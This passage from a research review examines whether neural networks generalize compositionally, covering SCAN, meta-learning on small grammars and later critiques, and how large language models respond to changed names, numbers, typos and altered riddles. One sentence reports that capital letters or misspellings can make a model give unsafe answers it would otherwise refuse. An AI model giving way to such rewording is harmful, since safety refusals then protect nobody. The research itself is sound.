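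CI in its present form could explain only part of the pattern, because it ignores word order and counts repeated words once. "Jump left after walk" and "walk left after jump" contain the same words, so they get the same score. By a count made for this report, the 1,764 walk–run pairs of the jump split contain at most 104 different sets of words, or about 17 pairs per set. If interference as CI measures it decided the outcome, all discordant pairs with the same set of words would favour the same verb. Many exceptions in even a single network would show that something else also affected the outcome.

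Interference and similarity can also lead to opposite predictions. A network has to place "jump" near the other verbs to treat it like them, and with larger vocabularies the vector for "jump" did move closer to theirs as accuracy rose. Under CI, however, that closeness is a risk whenever "jump" and another verb occur in one command. If "walk" is closer to "jump" than "run" is, interference predicts more failures with "walk", while an account based on similarity would more naturally predict more with "run".

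One could use the jump split to test whether CI predicts which commands fail. This would involve training many networks with different seeds, finding the discordant walk–run pairs in each, and checking how often the failing command has the higher CI. Length and word frequency could not explain a result above 50 per cent, because the two verbs are equivalent in the data. Each network would count as one sample.

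## Whether training on many small grammars removes the scattered errors

A network trained on SCAN learns one fixed meaning for each word, and accidents of training can leave it better at "walk" than at "run". Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) instead trains the network on many thousands of small artificial grammars that give the same words different meanings. A word that means red in one grammar may mean blue or "repeat three times" in the next, so the network has to infer each grammar from examples in its input. If scattered errors come from what a network has stored about particular words, this training should remove most of them, because what it stores about a word in one grammar is of little use in the next.

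Lake and Baroni (2023) wrote in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that they "successfully address" Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge, because a standard network trained with MLC can be as systematic as people. Two groups of critics have since tested the same networks on new commands, with mixed results.

### One episode

MLC uses an ordinary encoder-decoder transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Its grammars follow the pattern of the coloured-circle language from the 2019 experiment with people, which has four words for colours and three function words. Lake and Baroni kept that language out of training and used it as the test grammar. It looks like this with one assignment of words to meanings.

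| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | "dax" is red |
| fep ("thrice") | repeat the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is red red red |
| blicket ("surround") | put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | "wif blicket dax" is green red green |
| kiki ("after") | give the part after it first, then the part before it | "dax kiki lug" is blue red |

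A training episode has the same form but uses a different grammar.

1. A program pairs four words with four colours at random and invents three function rules. Each rule takes one or two arguments and arranges two to eight copies of them in some order.
2. The program generates 14 study examples and 10 queries from this grammar.
3. The network receives a query and all 14 study examples as one long string. It never receives the rules.
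4. The network produces a row of colours, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct row more probable. The study examples also serve as queries, so the network practises finding and copying an answer that is already in its input.
5. The next episode brings a new grammar. After 50 passes through 100,000 episodes, the weights stay fixed, and anything the network learns about a new grammar has to come from the examples in its input.

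The study examples for the test grammar show "zup" only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. In the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", "kiki" applies last, so the network has to work out the two parts around it first. "Dax blicket zup" gives red yellow red, and "zup fep" gives three yellows. The output for the part after "kiki" comes first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red.

Lake and Baroni also trained a version to make human-like mistakes. For a fifth of the queries, they replaced the correct answer with one that either gave each word a single circle or sometimes mixed up the arguments of a function.

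### Results on SCAN and against people

Meta-learning works very well on SCAN. The table gives error rates in per cent for the same transformer with and without it, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, around-right | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, opposite-right | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, 18 lexical gaps | 6.08 | 0.87 |

The scattered errors have almost disappeared on this test. An error rate of 0.22 per cent is about 17 errors in the 7,706 jump commands, so at most about 17 of the 1,764 walk–run pairs can be discordant in an average run (an original calculation). Independent errors at the 2019 rate would make about 750 pairs discordant.

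Much of MLC's success comes from its training data, though. In each SCAN episode, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of "walk", "run", "look", "jump", "left" and "right", so "jump" could appear in commands such as "jump twice" with some other action as its meaning. It therefore no longer appeared only on its own. As with the equivariant networks, the researchers had to specify which words are interchangeable, although they did not have to specify which action belongs to which word. Shuffling words does not create new structures, and MLC failed every item on SCAN's length split, just as it did on the structural gaps in COGS.

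Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 participants from their earlier experiment with coloured circles. The next table shows the results as percentages, with the network's answers sampled from the probabilities it assigned.

| Measure | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Share of errors with one circle per word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
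| Share of errors on "after" that kept the order of the input | 23.3 | 13.8 |

When the network gave its most probable answer instead, the best training run got every query right. The same transformer, trained only on the 14 study examples, got no queries right in any of ten runs.

The match in overall accuracy is less impressive because Lake and Baroni chose the share of altered training answers to be close to the human error rate. A symbolic program with the correct grammar and the same mixture of mistakes predicted people's answers roughly as well as MLC did. MLC was clearly better only at predicting people's guesses about invented phrases. The perfect score also comes from just ten queries. Lake and Baroni repeated them with 100 random assignments of words and colours, but the structure of the commands stayed the same.

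### One command in different colours

Goodale and Mascarenhas took a network that Lake and Baroni had trained on data without human-like mistakes. They kept the test grammar and its study examples, and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new query strings. They tested the network on each string with every possible assignment of words and colours.

The network answered 51 of the strings correctly with every assignment, 24 with only some assignments, and 25 with none.

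This experiment comes close to the full minimal-pair count that the 2019 paper lacked. Training treats all colours alike, apart from small imbalances in the random draw, so two versions of a string that differ only in their colours make a fair pair. The 25 strings that always failed produce no discordant pairs, which is consistent with a network that lacks some rule or misapplies it the same way every time. The other 24 show scattered errors, because the outcome depends on the words or colours while the structure of the command stays the same. Meta-training evidently left errors of both kinds.

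Goodale and Mascarenhas call failures on particular strings the first level of unsystematic behaviour. Their main example is "c₁ surround cₕ after cₕ thrice", where cₕ is the held-out colour, which appears only by itself in the study examples, and c₁ is another colour. The query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" has this form. The network often failed on it but succeeded on "cₕ surround cₕ after cₕ thrice", which Lake and Baroni had included in their test. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

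This contrast is weaker than they suggest. The string the network got right contains only one colour, so the correct answer is six circles of that colour. A network that mixed up the order of the parts, or applied "surround" to the whole rest of the string, would still give that answer, so the success does not show that the network can handle the structure. Comparing different versions of the string it got wrong avoids this problem.

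That comparison is their second level, which concerns details that should not matter. The string has 4,320 versions. With the study examples in their original order, the network got 62.1 per cent of the versions right when green was the held-out colour, but only 16.1 per cent when it was yellow. Nothing in the grammar or the training procedure makes yellow harder. By this report's calculation from the published figures, the held-out colour accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between right and wrong answers, so most of the variation must depend on the other colours and the choice of words. This is much like the convolutional network producing the jump after "walk" but omitting it after "run".

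All these results come from one trained network. Another run should be about as likely to have trouble with green as with yellow, by the symmetry argument. The weakness with yellow is therefore probably an accident of that run, but the method may typically produce some weakness of this kind. Testing the string on many networks trained with different seeds would show whether they have similar weaknesses and whether the affected color varies.

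The string is also ambiguous. On the intended reading, "after" joins the two parts "c₁ surround cₕ" and "cₕ thrice", but the string could also mean that c₁ surrounds everything that follows. The study examples show "surround" only between two single colours, which favours the intended reading. The table gives the network's answers as percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Answer | Original order of examples | Shuffled order |
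|---|---|---|
| Correct on the intended reading | 46 | 64 |
| Correct on the other reading | 24 | 22 |
| Correct on neither reading | 30 | 14 |

Goodale and Mascarenhas report accuracies of "at most" 70 and 86 per cent, counting either reading as correct. Given the ambiguity, a model can be excused for choosing the wrong reading, but not for switching between readings when only the colours or words have changed, because the evidence for each reading is the same in every version.

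The second column gives results with the study examples shuffled, which Goodale and Mascarenhas added because Lake suggested that the network might have had trouble with one particular order. Shuffling helped considerably, so part of the original result was bad luck with the order. But the order carries no information about the grammar, and the network had trained on examples in shuffled order, so this is another case of the network being sensitive to an accidental difference. Even with shuffling, accuracy ranged from 41.4 per cent with yellow held out to 75.8 per cent with red.

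### Repeating once, four times or nine times

The third level concerns new rules. In meta-training, every function rule arranged between two and eight copies of its arguments. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the meaning of "thrice" in the test grammar to "repeat n times" and gave the network study examples of the new rule. The network could learn the rule for n from 2 to 8, with accuracy falling as n rose, but not for 1 or 9. Memory for long outputs can't explain the failure at 1, because repeating something once leaves it unchanged. Outside the range from 2 to 8, the network could not even copy an answer that was already in its input.

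A limit on output length probably explains part of this. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues tested MLC networks whose longest training answers had eight circles. When given the first eight circles of a longer answer, the networks stopped there with a probability of at least 98 per cent. Such a network would almost always fail to repeat a colour nine times, even if it had inferred the rule.

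The gradual decline from n = 2 to n = 8 may have the same cause. Some of Goodale and Mascarenhas's queries combine "repeat n times" with another function, so their answers exceed the eight-circle limit well before n reaches 8. Willkomm and colleagues tested rules that make two to eight copies, applying each rule only once, so the answer always fit. Accuracy stayed above 93 per cent for every number of copies, although the longer rules were rare in training.

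Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on different mixtures of rules, one of which left out rules that produce four copies. The network trained on that mixture could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training included both shorter and longer rules. It seems to have learned a separate skill for each number of copies. The missing-rule hypothesis predicts this kind of gap, which exactly matches the one in the training data.

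### Systematic and non-systematic errors

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the type of error matters more than the number. They call an error systematic if it results from a wrong assumption that the model applies consistently. For example, a model might always read an ambiguous command in the unintended way, but it might well have answered correctly with the right assumption. They describe non-systematic errors, which follow from no such assumption, as erratic "glitches" and consider them much worse because nobody can tell what needs correcting. In their view, a successful meta-learning system may still make systematic errors but should consistently avoid non-systematic ones.

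By these definitions, the people who ignored the reversal in "dax kiki lug" made systematic errors, and a discordant walk–run pair contains a non-systematic error.

Woydt and colleagues applied the distinction to the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check their networks during training. They drew ten answers to each query from the version of the network trained with human-like mistakes. It did worst on grammar 133, where 41 per cent of its answers were correct. This grammar has one function word that means "twice" and another that means "thrice", and the network often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

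"Twice" appears only once in the study examples, in a command of the form "X thrice twice" whose answer is six circles. If "twice" meant "thrice", the answer would be nine circles. The network's apparent assumption that "twice" means "thrice" contradicts this example, but someone who knew about the assumption could still predict many of the wrong answers.

Other answers in the same grammar were less consistent. "X before Y twice" can mean that only Y is doubled or that the whole phrase is, and the network sometimes gave one answer and sometimes the other. Some of its answers fitted neither reading and would be correct only if "twice" could also mean "thrice" and applied to the whole phrase. In another grammar, the network grouped the words around one function in the same unintended way almost every time. The same network can therefore make systematic errors in one grammar and both systematic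 and unsystematic errors in another.

Much of the apparent inconsistency between the ten answers comes from the network's training to imitate human mistakes and from chance in choosing the output. Lake and Baroni had trained this version to give human-like wrong answers about a fifth of the time, and Woydt and colleagues drew its answers at random. Willkomm and colleagues found that the same version was right on 95.7 per cent of queries when it gave its most probable answer and on 83.8 per cent when its answers were drawn at random. For the version without human-like mistakes, the figures were 95.2 and 92.6 per cent.

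Grammar 133 is an exception. It was the worst or second worst of the 200 for all five networks that Willkomm and colleagues tried, including an LSTM and a network trained without human-like mistakes. Errors that all five networks share must have something to do with the grammar or its study examples. The single, rather indirect example of "twice" is an obvious possible cause.

Woydt and colleagues also questioned how new the 200 grammars were. They compared only the function rules, ignoring the names of the words, and found that 179 of the grammars used a combination of three rules that had already appeared in training. The network could do well on these by recognising the combination and working out which word belonged to which rule.

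### Accuracy by type of rule

In November 2026, several members of the same group published a much larger set of tests. Willkomm and colleagues used MLC to train their own transformer and an LSTM, and compared them with three networks that Lake and Baroni had released. On 2,000 queries from the 200 grammars, their transformer answered 95.2 per cent correctly and the LSTM 87.8 per cent.

These averages depend heavily on easy queries. About three-quarters of the queries belonged to types on which both networks exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. The transformer was right more than 99 per cent of the time when a query used no function word, or when its main function word applied to the single word before it. When the main function word joined two phrases that could be any length, accuracy was 74.0 per cent for the transformer and 48.9 per cent for the LSTM. In 96 of its 97 errors, the transformer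 used only colours that belonged in the answer but put them in the wrong order or repeated them the wrong number of times.

Longer commands were harder even when their length was within the range used in training. The transformer's accuracy on new queries fell from 98.4 per cent for two-word commands to 64.5 per cent for eight-word commands, and Willkomm and colleagues found a similar decline when they kept the grammar and the study examples the same. Accuracy also varied among commands of the same length. They tested seven-word commands that all used the same rule, a function that reverses its two arguments. Accuracy was 74 to 78 per cent when one argument was a single word and 36 to 51 per cent when both were longer.

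More examples of the grammar did not always improve accuracy. One transformer trained with 15 study examples got 88 per cent of new queries right when given 25 examples, but only 41 per cent when given 40. A learner that extracts rules should do at least as well with more examples, although the longer input may itself have caused errors.

Willkomm and colleagues then replaced one rule in a grammar with a rule of their choice and gave the transformer study examples of the new rule. The table shows the percentage of study examples it reproduced and the percentage of new queries it answered correctly. All arguments here are single words.

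| Position or effect of the function word | In meta-training | Study examples | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After its one argument | yes | 100 | 94 |
| Between its two arguments | yes | 100 | 95 |
| Before its one argument | no | 91 | 45 |
| Before its two arguments | no | 69 | 13 |
| After its two arguments | no | 68 | 15 |
| Takes three arguments | no | 100 | 34 |
| Takes two arguments, repeats the first and drops the second | no | 100 | 31 |
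| Leaves its one argument unchanged | no | 38 | 6 |

A change that seems trivial to a human reader, such as moving the function word to the front, made the network fail. Its errors followed clear patterns. When the function word came first, the network usually gave one circle for every word in the command, as if the function word were a colour. No rule in its training had produced a single circle, and when a rule should have left a colour unchanged, the network gave that colour twice in at least 95 per cent of simple commands.

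The transformer also failed with a colour word that stood for two circles. The study examples showed the word only in combinations, from which its meaning could be worked out. In all 1,000 such grammars, the network answered the word by itself with one circle instead of two. In 328 of them, it had reproduced all 14 study examples perfectly, so no single grammar fits both those answers and its answer to the word alone.

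Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine, fitting new words into patterns familiar from meta-training, but do not derive rules from the examples that they could apply anywhere. As a control, the researchers used 19 rules with seven copies in arrangements that had never occurred with that type of function word in training. The transformer was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for arrangements that had occurred, so rarity alone did not cause the failures in the table. The result is weaker evidence of recombination because, as the researchers point out, commands with the same form and the same answers could have occurred in training under a slightly different hidden rule.

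### A chain of two rules

The most informative test stays within the range of lengths and rule types covered in training. It uses two functions, f and g, which both join the part before them to the part after them, but f reverses the order of the two parts and g keeps it. The study examples show each function alone and both combinations of the two. Willkomm and colleagues checked that all permitted grammars that fit these examples give the same answers to the queries, so each query had only one right answer.

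In one version of the grammar, where a, b, c and d stand for colour words, the query "a f b g c f d" works out as follows.

1. "b g c" gives b c.
2. "a f" applied to that result puts a last: b c a.
3. Joining b c a to d with f puts d first: d b c a.

The transformer got none of the 5,000 complete queries of the form "a f b g c f d" right. It answered the first part, "a f b g c", correctly every time, and when Willkomm and colleagues supplied that result and asked for the last step, "b c a f d", it was right 98.8 per cent of the time. In 80.5 per cent of the complete queries it reversed all four colours to give d c b a, which would be correct if all three function words were f. It made no mistakes on queries with three f's. In a mirror-image test with g, f and g, it was right on 2.6 per cent of the complete queries and 100 per cent of the time on each part.

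These failures are not scattered, unlike the colour-dependent ones that Goodale and Mascarenhas found. With zero correct answers out of 5,000, across 500 grammars with randomly chosen words, there can be no discordant pairs. The three released transformers also failed, with at most 4.6 per cent correct on the first type of query and 2.6 per cent on the second. They did not all make the same mistakes. The one trained without human-like errors mostly gave answers that would have been right with a different grouping of the words or a different order of the rules.

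The failure on the chain resembles the template gaps that Loula and colleagues found on SCAN. The network can handle f, g and three uses of f, but it lacks the pattern in which f and g alternate. A system that followed rules would not need that pattern, because two steps it can already perform would give the answer. This test is uninformative about the LSTM, which often failed on the parts as well.

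### What MLC's authors promised

Lake and Baroni had predicted several of these failures. They wrote that MLC should succeed when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries are unlike its study examples. They did not expect a standard network to generalise to episodes unlike those in training. Repeating something nine times, putting the function word first and giving a colour word two circles are all outside the training distribution. Failures on such rules count against human-like flexibility in general, but they don't contradict Lake and Baroni's claims about MLC.

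The remaining failures are harder to excuse. The string that works with green but fails with yellow and the chain of f and g both use rule types, lengths and words that were part of training. A defender could reply that the network still had too little practice with such strings. About 77 per cent of the training queries apply at most one function, and only 8 per cent have six or more words, so a seven-word chain with three functions must have been rare. This explanation is plausible, but a defender who offers it concedes much of the critics' point, because the network would then need practice with each combination of rules that it had already learned separately.

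Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, come closest to a published reply, but they defend the general approach without answering the critics' specific findings. They argue that networks failed many classic tests because ordinary training neither rewarded the relevant skill nor let them practise it, and that meta-learning does both. They apply the idea to systematic generalization, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, learning from a few examples and reasoning in several steps. They accept that meta-learning depends on new problems being similar to those in training, and suggest that further progress may require larger models trained on more varied problems.

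Willkomm and colleagues doubt that more examples would be enough. Training on alternating chains, they argue, would add one more familiar pattern without enabling the network to work out new ones. They cite *Compositional-ARC*, in which removing two-step combinations of visual rules from meta-training reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from 87 to 21 per cent. To test this directly, they propose training on a wider range of grammars to see whether the failure on chains disappears or only moves to longer chains. Retraining would take little compute because the network is small.

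The comparison with people is still incomplete. Lake and Baroni claimed human-like systematicity, not perfection, and their participants got about a fifth of the original queries wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody had tested people on their new strings, but they strongly suspect that people would do better and think it is up to MLC's supporters to find out. Willkomm and colleagues also say that human performance on their new rules and chains is unknown. Many people might also fail to work out from 14 examples how to group a seven-word chain. But someone who can learn to repeat a colour three or five times could very likely learn to repeat it four times, and someone who understands a command when one of its circles is green would very likely understand it when that circle is yellow.

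## Whether large language models still fail on equivalent inputs

MLC's network has 1.4 million parameters and learns only from small artificial grammars. Large language models have billions of parameters and learn from much of the text on the internet, where common words occur in many contexts. If scattered errors come from a lack of varied data, these models should make few of them.

GPT-4's score of 58 per cent on the MLC task in 2023 is now only of historical interest, because the models of 2026 are far more capable. Their answers still sometimes change, however, when a name, number or spelling in the input changes. These changes are harder to interpret than similar changes on SCAN, because nobody can check whether two English words are distributionally equivalent in a model's training data.

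### Results on SCAN and COGS

According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), the specialised methods that come close to solving these benchmarks need either extra training data or designs that nobody has shown to work elsewhere.

General-purpose language models do worse, even after training on the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models first went through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct output symbol by symbol, and then through reinforcement learning, which scores only whole outputs.

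1. The model generates eight outputs for the same input.
2. Each output earns a reward r of 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise.
3. Training raises or lowers the probability of each output in proportion to (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the average of the eight rewards and σ their standard deviation. If all eight outputs are wrong, none of them stands out and there is nothing to reinforce.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. CFQ is a benchmark that tests whether models can translate English questions into database queries.

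| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, turn-left | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

The SCAN scores are surprisingly low, given that the best recurrent networks of 2018, trained from scratch, averaged 90.3 per cent on turn-left and 20.8 per cent on the length split. The fine-tuning settings may partly explain the low scores, but pretraining on English did not solve the problem.

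The COGS scores look better, but 18 of the 21 gaps in COGS are lexical. By this report's own calculation, a model that handled all the lexical gaps and none of the structural ones would score 85.7 per cent. Scores of 81 to 84 per cent are what we would expect if models still handle new words better than new structures, though the study gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model translated 11.0 per cent of commands in the length split correctly on the first try and 23.8 per cent at least once in ten tries. About 13 per cent of the commands therefore went from wrong to right with no change of wording, so some of the failures were due to chance. About 76 per cent were wrong on every try. Reinforcement learning raised the first-try figure to 18.6 per cent but left the ten-try figure at 23.8 per cent, so it mainly made the model more reliable on commands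 it could already translate sometimes.

On CFQ and GeoQuery (a set of geography questions), supervised models tended to fill their wrong answers with three-symbol fragments that were common in training but did not belong in the correct output, so these errors were not entirely random. Reinforcement learning weakened this tendency.

We learn little from prompting a model with SCAN without fine-tuning it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) point out in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that the splits control what a network learns only if it is trained from scratch, and that pretraining text probably includes similar material. A language model may therefore have already been trained on text like the commands that the jump split holds out.

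*COGITAO* (2025) tests whether models can combine transformations of a grid, such as moving and rotating an object. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well on combinations shown in the prompt's examples, but their accuracy fell sharply on combinations missing from them. They did better when the prompt called a transformation "rotate90" than when it used an arbitrary code such as "t2". Both prompts require the same operation, but the name "rotate90" also describes the operation, so this is not a fair minimal pair. A combination missing from the prompt may also have occurred in the models' training.

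Even a perfect score on SCAN would not show that a model can work out which actions to take, because each command already specifies the actions and their order. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained small transformers to find a sequence of actions that turns one grid of numbers into another. The largest solved 79.6 per cent of ordinary test puzzles but 55.3 per cent of puzzles in which the actions interacted more. When the input included all but the last action, accuracy on the latter puzzles rose to roughly the level on ordinary ones.

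### Changed names and numbers

Other tests keep the steps needed to solve a problem and change its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, including two early reasoning models from OpenAI. The models usually wrote out their working, with the most probable next piece of text selected at each step.

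Accuracy on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names had a smaller effect than changing the numbers.

All the sets use the same templates, so these gaps can arise only if individual problems flip between right and wrong. The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how often this happens. (The figures here are original calculations.) Among 50 sets, the best and worst scores normally lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 12 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If p is the chance that a model solves a random version of a given template, the variance of the set scores is

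average of p(1 − p) ÷ 100,

and two random versions of that template give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). About 14 per cent of pairs would then be discordant for Gemma2-9B and 22 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini.

For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems differed from average accuracy on the new versions by more than one standard deviation, and was usually higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models' training data had included the original problems. They concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

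Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and a better statistical method. Their method gave each template its own baseline difficulty, because the 50 versions of a problem are not independent of each other. With this method, the difference between originals and new versions was significant for only eight of the 20 models.

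They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. To correct for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so a problem with the numbers 5, 20 and 300 gets 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5. With this correction, the difference remained significant for only four of the eight.

The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a separate heading, which suggests that the model had trouble matching numbers to what they described. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than copied patterns.

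This reanalysis weakens the claim that models generally do worse on new versions, but it does not show that their answers are stable. If a model goes from right to wrong on some problems and from wrong to right on equally many, its average accuracy does not drop, even though each change is a flip. A test based on 100 original problems can also miss a small but real drop.

Randomly chosen versions of a problem may miss the hardest ones. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches for versions on which a model would fail. The search starts from one version, changes one slot at a time, keeps the versions whose answers produce internal vectors furthest from those of correct answers, and repeats. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 17.6 per cent lower on the versions the search explored than on the original problems, compared with 9.7 per cent lower on randomly chosen versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B,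 the drops were 9.0 and 2.2 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3 per cent under the search.

A search for failures exaggerates how common they are, and it also depends on the model's answers. Measures of how predictable the question's wording was to Llama-3.1-8B barely separated successes from failures, and the feature interference that Lu and colleagues measured was also only a weak predictor. Each step of the search compares versions that differ in one slot, so they are a kind of minimal pair. How often a single step flips the answer would be more useful here than the average drop, but Mondorf and colleagues do not report it.

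### Typos and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on questions with altered wording or formatting. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
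| Typos and spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale has not stopped models from failing on equivalent inputs. This is true of typos, but the two commercial models handle extra characters far better than the small one does, and paraphrasing barely affects Claude Opus 4.5. The figures also overstate typical effects, because they use the worst result in each group.

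To measure how often single questions flip, they divide the total variance in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

The second part, the variance within questions, is large when a model answers the same question sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. It accounts for up to half of the total variance. It is the average of p(1 − p), as in the calculation for *GSM-Symbolic*. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the total variance is 0.16. If half of that were within questions, the model would get one of two random versions of a question right and the other wrong 16 per cent of the time.

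Some of that disagreement has causes other than wording. Each version of a question was run only once, so Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of wording. Typos are also an imperfect test of equivalence. Nearly all the altered questions still contained the necessary information, but misspelled words are harder for people to read too.

### Altered riddles

Slightly changing a familiar problem can show whether a model is answering the question it was given or a well-known one that resembles it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is possible simply because Monday follows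 Sunday.

Nine models answered every riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. A hundred people each answered six of the riddles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, all nine together, and the people.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
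| All nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

In 90.8 per cent of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still contained a trick. Memorisation seems to have contributed to these errors. The best-performing models could continue 43 per cent of the genuine riddles almost word for word when given the first 40 per cent of the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

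A question phrased like a riddle usually does have a trick, so an obvious answer can seem suspicious, and Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models' behaviour may be statistically reasonable. But people had the same reason for suspicion, since they received genuine and altered riddles mixed together, and they mostly gave the plain answer to the altered ones. The comparison between people and models is less even on genuine riddles, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle.

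These failures differ from the 2019 errors in two ways. The two versions of the riddle need different answers, so the test resembles a grammatical minimal pair more than a SCAN pair. The errors also run in one direction instead of being scattered, and someone who knows the original riddle can often predict them. They are good evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that not all language models have this weakness.

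### Two readings

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks now show much of the compositional ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they would lack. They write that today's models do not show "extreme sensitivity to wording or formatting", but describe this observation as anecdotal. They add that the models can combine ideas that rarely occur together, for instance in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

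Griffiths and colleagues also concede that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise refuse, behavior they call "more piecemeal than systematic". But people are imperfect too. Like models, they judge an argument's logic less accurately when they have beliefs about its conclusion. Griffiths and colleagues think the gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever before.

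Mirzadeh and colleagues see similar sensitivity as a sign of pattern matching. The disagreement is partly about what standard to apply. A six-point drop after a typo is not extreme, but a system that applied a rule regardless of wording would show no drop. The researchers do not form two fixed camps. Griffiths also worked on the riddle study, and Lake helped create SCAN.

Dhar and colleagues tested whether models' answers reflect, for instance, that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. The results were uneven, and larger or instruction-tuned models often did worse. Yet a simple classifier could recover information about the correct answers from every model's internal vectors at rates above chance.

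This looks like competence without performance, but the evidence is limited. The classifier shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Several models also had identical scores, such as 33.33 on the vehicle-and-animal test, probably because each gave the same answer to every question. If so, their scores are weak evidence of whether they can combine an adjective with a noun.

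### What a changed answer can show

Suppose a model consistently solves a problem about Sophia but fails the same problem when the name is changed to Claire. Its answer then depends on the name, which is irrelevant to the problem. This conclusion requires no knowledge of the training data.

The cause is a separate question. Unlike "walk" and "run" in the jump split, "Sophia" and "Claire" appear differently in the training data, and the tokenizer may also split them into different numbers of tokens.

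Random variation in the output is easier to control, although few of these studies controlled it fully. Always choosing the most probable next token makes an answer repeatable, but when two tokens are almost equally probable early in the working, the model can still choose differently for two versions of the same problem and continue differently from there. Fascendini and colleagues repeated each riddle ten times, enough to measure how often an unchanged riddle gets different results, but they report only averages.

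Step-by-step reasoning also makes error rates harder to interpret, because a model can correct its own mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10 per cent of first attempts, whatever the name in the problem, and corrects four-fifths of those mistakes when it checks its work. Discordant pairs, in which it solves only one of the two versions, would fall from 18 to about 4 per cent, even though its first attempts were as irregular as before. A low rate of discordant pairs in a reasoning model therefore does not show that each step follows a rule.

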